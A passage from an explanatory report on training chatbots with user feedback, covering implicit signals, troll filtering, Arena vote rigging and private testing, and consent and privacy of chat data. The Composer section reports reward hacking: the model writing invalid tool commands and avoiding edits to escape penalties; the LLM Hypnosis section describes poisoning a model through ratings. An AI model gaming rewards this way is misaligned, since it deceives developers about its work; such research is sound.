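Developers can learn from what users do instead of interpreting what they write, but they still have to choose which behavior to reward. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried several signals from conversations with BlenderBot, Meta's research chatbot. For each signal, they trained a model to predict it, generated 20 possible replies and selected the one the model scored highest. Crowdworkers then compared the selected replies with the original chatbot's.

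| Signal used to select replies | Wins minus losses, percentage points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user writes back | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least five words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting replies that kept the conversation going made the chatbot more provocative without making it better. People write back when they are annoyed as well as when they are interested. Selecting for joyful reactions halved the number of controversial replies, although it can also reward flattery.

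### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors provide a clearer signal. An editor can show a suggested completion in gray, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant.

Cursor's completion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to train such a model to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the company wants to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is

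0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained to maximize the reward learns to make no suggestion below that point. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's length. Otherwise a model could earn a high reward by completing only short, obvious pieces of code.

The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The two changes almost cancel out, so programmers got about as much useful code as before. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and reject 49 instead of 70. Having fewer irrelevant suggestions is an improvement because they are distracting, but it doesn't show that the model had become better at writing code.

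Acceptance is also an ambiguous signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method that records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, so a good suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer takes longer than that to consider it. Programmers can also accept code and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and a 20% increase in characters that users accepted and kept. The second figure is closer to a measure of useful code.

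### New versions every few hours

Feedback on an old model can be misleading for a new one, so Cursor replaces its models quickly. Releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. For Composer, its model for larger programming tasks, the full cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues turn users' reactions into rewards, update the model and test it before release.

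In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Cursor users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are modest, but they come from people using the product for real work, and neither measure relies on an LLM judge to decide which answer is better. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have contributed to these gains.

Training on live behavior also led to reward hacking. Composer has to use tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool command. Composer learned to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

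Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Tab's reward intentionally gives a score of zero for doing nothing, but in Composer's reward this let the model avoid difficult work. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users, because people trying to get work done will notice. This argument is persuasive when a program fails to run, but less so for a hidden security flaw, which a programmer may accept and keep for months.

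### When learning from users decays

Small errors in interpreting feedback can build up when a model keeps training on its own work. Kongsilp simulated this with Qwen3 models small enough that they might run on a phone. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. In the main experiments, the tasks were purchases in a simulated online shop.

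When the true outcome determined what the model learned from, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level in a year-long run. Models that judged their own attempts after hearing the user's reaction peaked at about 52 on the sixth day, had returned to their starting score after two weeks, and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to interpret the reactions. The second version of this interpreter scored polite goodbyes as approval. One simulated shopper, who had received nothing, thanked the shopping model warmly for trying and left, and the interpreter gave this its highest score. Three of five shopping models collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night. They had few other examples, so one mistake could make up most of a night's training.

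A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models using it stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks, then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few of their lessons were wrong, but they had only about two a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was available. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined. Giving a model two lessons a day based on true outcomes would show whether having too few lessons caused the decline.

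Reading users' reactions correctly didn't help when users couldn't see the result. In a customer service test, simulated customers thanked the agent without knowing whether it had changed their booking or order. Only 20% of the conversations selected for training had actually succeeded. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It also fell to 13% when training conversations were chosen by their true outcome, so bad feedback can't explain the whole decline.

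These models were very small and learned from simulated users, and most of what they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase. A company that combines feedback from thousands of people is much less likely to be misled by one customer's politeness, and it can test each version before release, as Cursor does. But more data won't help if most customers thank the agent for bookings that failed.

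Kongsilp suggests using later actions instead, such as returns and cancellations, because people don't return a purchase out of politeness, but this would require waiting. One simulated customer asked the agent to cancel several flights and thanked it even though it hadn't completed the task. A real customer would probably have complained when the airline failed to send a refund, but by then the model would have been training on the thanks for weeks.

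## Who can distort the ratings and votes?

Feedback can mislead by accident, as it did when the simulated customers thanked an agent for unfinished work. Some real users mislead chatbots on purpose, and anyone with a stake in Arena's rankings has a reason to vote dishonestly. Companies on the leaderboard can also raise their scores without voting, by testing many models and publishing only the best result.

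### Trolls on BlenderBot 3

Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot 3 attracted many hostile users after its launch in 2022. Xu and colleagues classified about 30% of participants as adversarial. Crowdworkers judged 23% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 5% in other conversations.

Publicity probably made this worse. A small advertising trial before launch drew far fewer hostile conversations. After the launch, many users wanted to discuss divisive politics, Meta or its chief executive. A company that runs a quiet pilot could therefore badly underestimate the hostility it will face later.

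BlenderBot users who gave a thumbs-down chose a reason and could add a comment. To check these ratings, the researchers had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and took the majority judgment.

| User's reaction | Crowdworkers called the message good, all conversations | Adversarial conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% | 80.9% |
| No rating | 82.5% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 70.5% | 65.9% |
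| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4% | 35.6% |

Crowdworkers liked about half of the messages that users disliked, after weighting the four reasons for disliking a message by how often users chose them. Trolls can't explain most of this disagreement, because it was about as high in ordinary conversations. Ratings from adversarial conversations were still informative. Someone who insults a chatbot may rate its answers honestly, so discarding every hostile conversation would waste good data.

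### Separating helpers from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for trolls by considering all of a user's labels together. Their most successful method has four steps:

1. Divide the labels into several parts.
2. Train a classifier on all but one part and have it predict the labels in the part left out. Repeat this for every part.
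3. Count how often each user disagrees with the predictions, and discard everything from users who disagree too often.
4. From the remaining users, discard only the individual labels that disagree.

One odd label is weak evidence that a user is a troll, so it helps to look at all of a user's labels together. Suppose the classifier disagrees with 20% of an honest user's labels and 70% of a troll's. If each user gives ten labels, discarding everyone with six or more disagreements would remove 85% of the trolls and fewer than 1% of the honest users.

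The researchers tested this on messages labeled safe or unsafe, with artificial trolls making up half the users. Without trolls, the trained classifier mislabeled 4% of new messages. When trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing suspicious labels one by one reduced it to 19%, and the four-step method reduced it to 12%. Knowing exactly which users were trolls would have reduced it to 8%.

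The four-step method failed against trolls who wrote only subtly abusive messages and marked them all as safe. The error rate was 21% with no filter and 28% with the method. A classifier that can't detect subtle abuse will presumably also label many of these messages safe.

### Did the filtered ratings improve the chatbot?

Meta used a simpler version of this filter, which discarded whole users, on about 94,000 thumbs ratings from BlenderBot 3. A reward model trained on the raw ratings was 80.7% accurate at telling good messages from bad ones, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and combining both sources gave 89.2%. The test favored the paid labels because crowdworkers had also labeled the test messages. Even so, trolls seem to have been a smaller problem than ordinary disagreement between users and annotators.

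Xu and colleagues then used ratings to train a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot. They measured how many of its replies their main reward model classified as good, and how closely its wording matched replies written by experts.

| Source of the training labels | Replies considered good | Overlap with expert replies |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' thumbs, used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
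| Reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Reward model trained on users' thumbs, paid labels and safety data | 90.4% | 17.5 |

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings worked much better when a reward model learned from them and then labeled every message, including the many that nobody had rated. Without paid labels, this method achieved most of the improvement by the first measure but only about a quarter by the second, so the value of the unpaid ratings depends heavily on the measure.

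The full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, was clearly better. Crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of its replies, compared with 85.3% for the original. Users gave a thumbs-up to 3.5% of its messages, compared with 2.1%, and a thumbs-down slightly less often. The experiment shows that data from a public chatbot can improve it. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing trolls, because the training combined users' ratings with paid labels and safety data, and Meta didn't train a version without the troll filter.

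### How many dishonest votes would change a ranking?

According to two simulations, a few hundred to a few thousand dishonest votes could move a model up or down Arena's rankings. Neither research team cast dishonest votes on the real site.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added dishonest votes to about 1.7 million past votes. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about ten places on average. Arena calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two models can change a third model's rank. Voting only when the favored model appeared raised it by about four places.

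*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports a simulation by researchers who worked with Arena's developers. Moving a model from one top-five place to another took between 163 and 3,756 votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast them because the site rarely showed that model. Limits on how often one person can use the site therefore make an attack much harder.

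Arena already had such limits, along with bot protection and checks for unusual voting. After the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, Arena began adding logins and more bot tests. When the study came out in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because Min and colleagues found in their simulation that careful attackers could avoid most detection.

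Filtering out surprising votes isn't a complete solution either. Min and colleagues tried discarding a vote if the losing model was expected to win at least 70% of the time, but dishonest voters could still move a model up six or seven places. The filter would also distort honest results. If one model wins 75% of its honest votes against another, discarding the upsets would make it appear to win every time.

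### Can a few ratings change what a model believes?

Training on ratings could let a dishonest user influence the answers other users get. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the model's replies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker, who rewarded a false claim about an invented animal. When the model had to choose between the false claim and the truth, it chose the false one 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%.

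Adding more honest ratings did little to counteract the malicious ones, because most of the honest ratings were about other subjects. With 100 malicious ratings among about 10,000 honest ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With 200 malicious ratings, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test where half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. But after 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's programming solutions contained an insecure setting that the attacker had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favor something it already knows than to teach it a new fact.

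The study used small models trained directly on unfiltered ratings, so it doesn't show how a commercial chatbot would respond, especially one whose developer first trains a reward model on many people's ratings. An account that gives hundreds of ratings on one subject should be easy to spot, because most people rarely rate anything. If developers limited each account's influence, an attacker would need many accounts.

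### Meta's 27 private models

Companies can distort Arena's rankings even if every voter is honest. Arena published scores only for models that companies released, so a company could test many variants privately and leave the weaker results unpublished. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering 2 million Arena battles and 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten over three months.

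Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on Arena, so they had an interest in the result. They identified private models mainly by asking each model who made it, which can produce mistakes. But LMArena didn't dispute the count of 27 in its reply.

### Why is the best of several scores too high?

Suppose a developer tests identical copies of a model whose true score is 1300. Each measured score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low.

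With one copy, the published score is equally likely to be 1290 or 1310, so it averages 1300. With two copies, the developer publishes 1290 only if both score 1290, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average published score rises to 1305. With five copies, all of them score 1290 only once in 32 attempts, and the average is just over 1309, even though the model is no better than before.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Chance could easily produce a 17-point difference from so few votes, but a developer allowed to choose which score to publish would naturally choose the higher one.

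The same problem can arise when every company submits only one model, because whichever ranks first has probably been a little lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and estimated that the top score was more than one percentage point too high on seven of them.

### How large was the advantage?

Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle how much testing multiple variants raises a rating. In one place, their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

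*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note making the same case, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. If one of Meta's 27 variants really appealed more to voters, choosing it wasn't a statistical error. LMArena says helping developers find their best model is part of its job. The defense is fair if the developer releases that variant, although the most popular variant isn't necessarily the most accurate.

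The part due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If Arena keeps the original 3,000 votes, an 11-point error should fall to about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000, so LMArena is right that the effect is temporary. But 11 points is more than the 7-point gap between the two leading text models in November 2026, and companies advertise their rankings when they release a model, before many new votes arrive.

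### Who received Arena's data?

Private testing also gives companies more of Arena's data. Based on how often models appeared in battles, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. These are only approximate shares of the prompts, because every battle sends the same prompt to two models.

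LMArena disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models, replying that they accounted for 40.9% of battles and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama. The 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's figure for open-weight models brings the share to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly agree about the totals.

LMArena and Singh et al. disagree more about fairness. LMArena says any developer can test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. Singh et al. found no private models from academic laboratories. Even if the testing policy is open to every developer, it can still favor companies that can afford to train dozens of variants.

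Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This can make rankings less reliable because users' prompts change. A model that stopped appearing when most prompts were in English keeps a score based on those prompts, even if it would do better with today's mix of languages. Open models were affected somewhat more often (88% to 89%) than proprietary ones (80%).

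### Does training on Arena data raise a model's score?

To estimate how useful the data was, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures of the same size. They then measured each resulting model's win rate against an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
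|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase in the model's win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%, not in its Arena score. The MMLU results suggest that the model had become better at Arena's kind of prompt without gaining general knowledge.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge and doesn't measure human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with Arena's prompts, but it doesn't show how many places a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

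Repeated prompts may be one reason the data helps. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. LMArena says that about 70% of each month's prompts are fresh, so developers could have seen the other 30% or so before.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because the model they could use seemed worse than some models ranked below it. The version on Arena was slightly different and "optimized for conversationality", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

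Surge AI, which sells paid annotation, gives an example of that version's style. When asked what time it was, Maverick produced several bulleted options with bold text and emojis. A chatbot without a clock can't tell the time, but it could have said so in one sentence. The example is consistent with this version's fall in the rankings once LMArena adjusted for tone and emojis.

More votes couldn't have fixed this problem. They would have given a more precise score for a model that the public couldn't use.

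### What has Arena changed?

LMArena's rules now limit its rankings to publicly released models with longer-term support. This should prevent another case like Maverick if LMArena also checks that the version on its site is the one released to the public.

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena also promised to mark retired models clearly and to state that every developer may test multiple variants. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. By the calculation above, an 11-point error would still be about 6.6 points when LMArena removed the label.

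Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish the score of every variant it tests and limit how many each company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena kept private testing and still publishes scores only for models that the public can use. Publishing the number of variants behind each score would be a smaller change that would let readers judge how much luck might have contributed.

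## Who may train on users' ratings and conversations?

Honest ratings are useful for training only if the developer is allowed to train on them. OpenAssistant's volunteers knowingly gave permission, while people who use ordinary chat products usually give it by leaving a setting switched on. Many ShareGPT users probably didn't realize that anyone might train a model on the conversations they posted.

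### What did contributors agree to?

OpenAssistant gives the clearest permission to train on its data. Kilcher and colleagues told volunteers that they were contributing to a public dataset, then released it under a fully permissive license, so both companies and researchers may train on it. However, the team recommends its own models only for academic research because they may behave unsafely.

WildChat's users also agreed to share their conversations, but those in Russia or China had more reason to accept. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT there, so refusing could leave them with no easy way to use it.

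Arena tells visitors that it shares some of their feedback with model developers. A single vote may count towards a ranking, help a developer improve a model, and help train Max, Arena's own commercial product. A visitor might accept the first use but object to the others, and can't choose between them when voting.

ShareGPT's users agreed to much less. Posting a conversation publicly makes it easy to copy, but it isn't consent to training. The difference was visible in a later dispute, when OpenAI let search engines index conversations that ChatGPT users had shared with others, then removed the feature after a public backlash (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*).

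### The default settings in chat products

King and colleagues at Stanford examined 28 policies and help pages from six American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Most of the documents date from May 2025, and Google and Meta may have changed their rules since. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describe those two companies' more recent rules.

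| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default? | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A setting called "Improve the model for everyone" | Indefinitely, as of 2025; temporary chats for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Users have to choose | Privacy setting | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | Yes | Privacy setting | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 or 36 |
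| Meta | Yes | Depends on the country | As long as Meta says it needs them |

Google's opt-out is less certain than the table suggests. King and colleagues list one in their summary, but elsewhere they write that Google doesn't offer a clear way to opt out. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a guide to chatbot privacy, says Gemini has its own privacy settings. It also reports that people in the European Union can object to Meta's use of their data, but King and colleagues found no clear opt-out in Meta's American policies.

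Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described the new policy as "giving users the choice", while King and colleagues at Stanford count it as a switch to training by default. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users had until October 8 to respond to a pop-up window, after which they couldn't keep using Claude without choosing. Asking everyone directly is better than relying on a setting that few people will find, but someone who wants to get back to work may accept the suggested option.

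ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have to opt out of training just as free users do, and Anthropic's consumer rules also cover its paid personal plans. Business customers get more protection. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its API or its business, education and healthcare workspaces, but organizations can opt in to sharing feedback and other data. Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to its commercial products either. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic normally deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days.

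Opting out of training has exceptions. OpenAI may still train on sessions in Daybreak, a program for sensitive cybersecurity work, when they come from personal accounts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for additional context from the user's programming environment. Anthropic may train misuse-detection models on conversations that its safety systems flag.

Opting out also doesn't undo earlier training. OpenAI promises only not to train on new conversations. Anthropic also excludes old ones from future training, but they remain in training runs already in progress and in finished models. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has gone further, making three companies delete algorithms as well as the personal data behind them, though it had not done this to a large language model developer when they wrote.

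### Pressing a button can override the opt-out

Even if a user has opted out of training, rating one answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Suppose someone who has opted out of training asks ChatGPT about a medical problem. Later in the same conversation, they ask how to descale a kettle and press thumbs-up on the answer. OpenAI may then train on the medical discussion too. The company needs the question and answer to interpret the rating, but it doesn't need everything the user wrote. Many people will assume that they have shared only their opinion of one answer.

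When a user presses either button, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years, compared with the usual 30 days for someone who doesn't allow training. It previously kept feedback for ten years. Anthropic may train on this feedback. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, the company removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations. It also leaves out files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied their contents into the chat. Anthropic doesn't explain whether deleting the chat also deletes the copy stored with the rating.

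The Stanford team found that Google's policies also list user feedback as training data, while Meta's don't specify whether the company uses it. But Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on users' heart reactions, so Meta does use some feedback.

### Who may use the model's answers?

Even with a user's permission, a developer may not be free to train on a chatbot's answers, because providers' terms restrict using those answers to build competing models. OpenAI doesn't have this problem when it trains on ChatGPT conversations, since its own models generated the answers. Another company that trains on a ShareGPT log is using OpenAI's answers as well as the user's questions.

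LMSYS cited OpenAI's terms when it limited its Vicuna demo to non-commercial use. It is less clear whether those terms apply to someone who downloads a public log but has never had an OpenAI account, since a contract normally binds only the people who accept it. A permissive license on the dataset doesn't settle this, because the publisher can't grant rights that belong to someone else.

Developers can avoid the restriction by keeping only the users' prompts and having a model with a suitable license write new answers. Feuer and Hegde did something similar when they used open models to answer WildChat's prompts. This works for supervised fine-tuning, but it loses the preference signal, because users voted on the original answers. Someone would have to judge the new ones.

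This problem is especially difficult for Arena's votes, because a single battle can contain answers from two companies with different terms. OpenAssistant largely avoids it because volunteers wrote most of its answers. Replies that people had copied from ChatGPT would have reintroduced the problem, which gave the project another reason to remove them.

### Personal information in conversations

King and colleagues warn that chatbot conversations may be especially likely to contain sensitive information, citing 2024 research by Mireshghallah and colleagues. The surrounding conversation can make a disclosure more revealing. For example, a user who mentions having HIV might also say how they contracted it.

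Removing names and addresses only partly protects users' privacy. WildChat collected conversations anonymously, but a user could still type their own name or describe a situation that a colleague would recognize. Many of the messages were sexual, and the people who wrote them would probably not want to be identified.

OpenAssistant relied on people to catch personal information. Volunteers could flag a message that contained it, and moderators then reviewed the message. The project kept deleted messages in its own records but left them out of the data it exported for training. Each message got a human check, which would be impractical for a log of millions of conversations. ShareLM instead lets donors remove private details before uploading. Donors know best what is private, but they may overlook details about other people.

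Of the six companies in the Stanford study, only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information from chats before training, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. It also blurs faces in images. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data, but neither gives a success rate.

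Human review creates another privacy risk. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It keeps reviewed chats for three years, separately from the user's account. King and colleagues also describe an investigation in which Meta contract workers told reporters they routinely saw identifiable information in users' chats. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

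A public dataset carries a greater risk than a company's private records, because nobody can recall the copies that other people have already downloaded.

### What happened to Character.AI's chats?

Even private records can pass to a new owner if the company holding them is sold. Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its business up for sale.

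The first dispute in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale was over whether a privacy ombudsman should review it. A Justice Department official, 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted the court to appoint one to say whether the company could sell user data and under what conditions. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

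In mid-November, Character.AI signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed only days earlier. The deal set a minimum price for an auction. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without fresh consent.

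The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out the objections of a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general. The planned sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The records also included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to flagged users.

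The attorneys general warned that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. The proposed terms also would not have stopped the buyer from training on the chats. The attorneys general asked the court to reject those terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. They also pointed out that Character.AI had told users, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

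Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a higher bid, which Character.AI valued at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

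Character.AI denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving so that people can keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer. Its reason for moving the chats is reasonable, since users would lose their chat histories if the records stayed behind. But a buyer that keeps the service running can also use the chats for other purposes, unless the court or the final contract prevents it.

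*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the states wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors. The promise about minors may not cover all of these chats. Someone who joined at 16 and is now 19 may no longer count as an under-18 user, even though much of their history dates from childhood. Character.AI's announcement doesn't address such cases, or children who registered with a false age.

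Other companies make similar promises. Anthropic, for example, says it doesn't sell users' data to third parties. Character.AI made its users one too, but it left unclear what would happen to their chats once the company itself was for sale.

### Whose preferences are missing?

Privacy rules also change what the data can show, because the people they exclude may want different things from a chatbot. Suppose 20% of users opt out, and 70% of them prefer short answers, compared with 50% of everyone else. Across all users, the share who prefer short answers is

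0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

The developer sees only the 50%. The four-point error equals the share of users who opted out multiplied by the difference between the two groups, so collecting more data from the remaining users won't reduce it. These numbers are invented. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages don't give the share of users who opt out, and King and colleagues studied written policies, not users' choices.

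The exclusion of business accounts probably affects some subjects more than others. By default, OpenAI may train on a lawyer's ChatGPT conversations from a personal account but not from an employer's workspace. Data on professional preferences may therefore come disproportionately from freelancers and people who use their own accounts at work.

Rules for minors differ enough to give each company a different mix of ages:

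- Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18, though it didn't require proof of age when King and colleagues examined its policies.
- Microsoft accepts teenagers but doesn't train on their chats if they are signed in.
- Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in.
- OpenAI and Meta accept users from the age of 13. King and colleagues infer that both probably train on teenagers' chats by default, and OpenAI now lets parents manage the setting for linked accounts.

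Excluding children's chats is a sensible protection, but a company that does so can't learn from its data how well its chatbot serves them.

Opting out affects implicit feedback more than ratings. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out writes "I said no vinegar", OpenAI can't train on the complaint unless the user also presses thumbs-down. Ratings may therefore represent a wider range of users than implicit feedback does, but they include privacy-conscious people only when those people choose to give one.

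OpenAI could use this difference to estimate part of the error, by comparing ratings from users who have and haven't opted out, for the same model and similar questions. A large gap would suggest that the rest of its training data is unrepresentative. A small gap would be less informative, because people who opt out and never rate anything would still be missing. To learn what they want, the company would have to ask them separately, for example by paying a representative sample of people to compare answers, as Prolific did.
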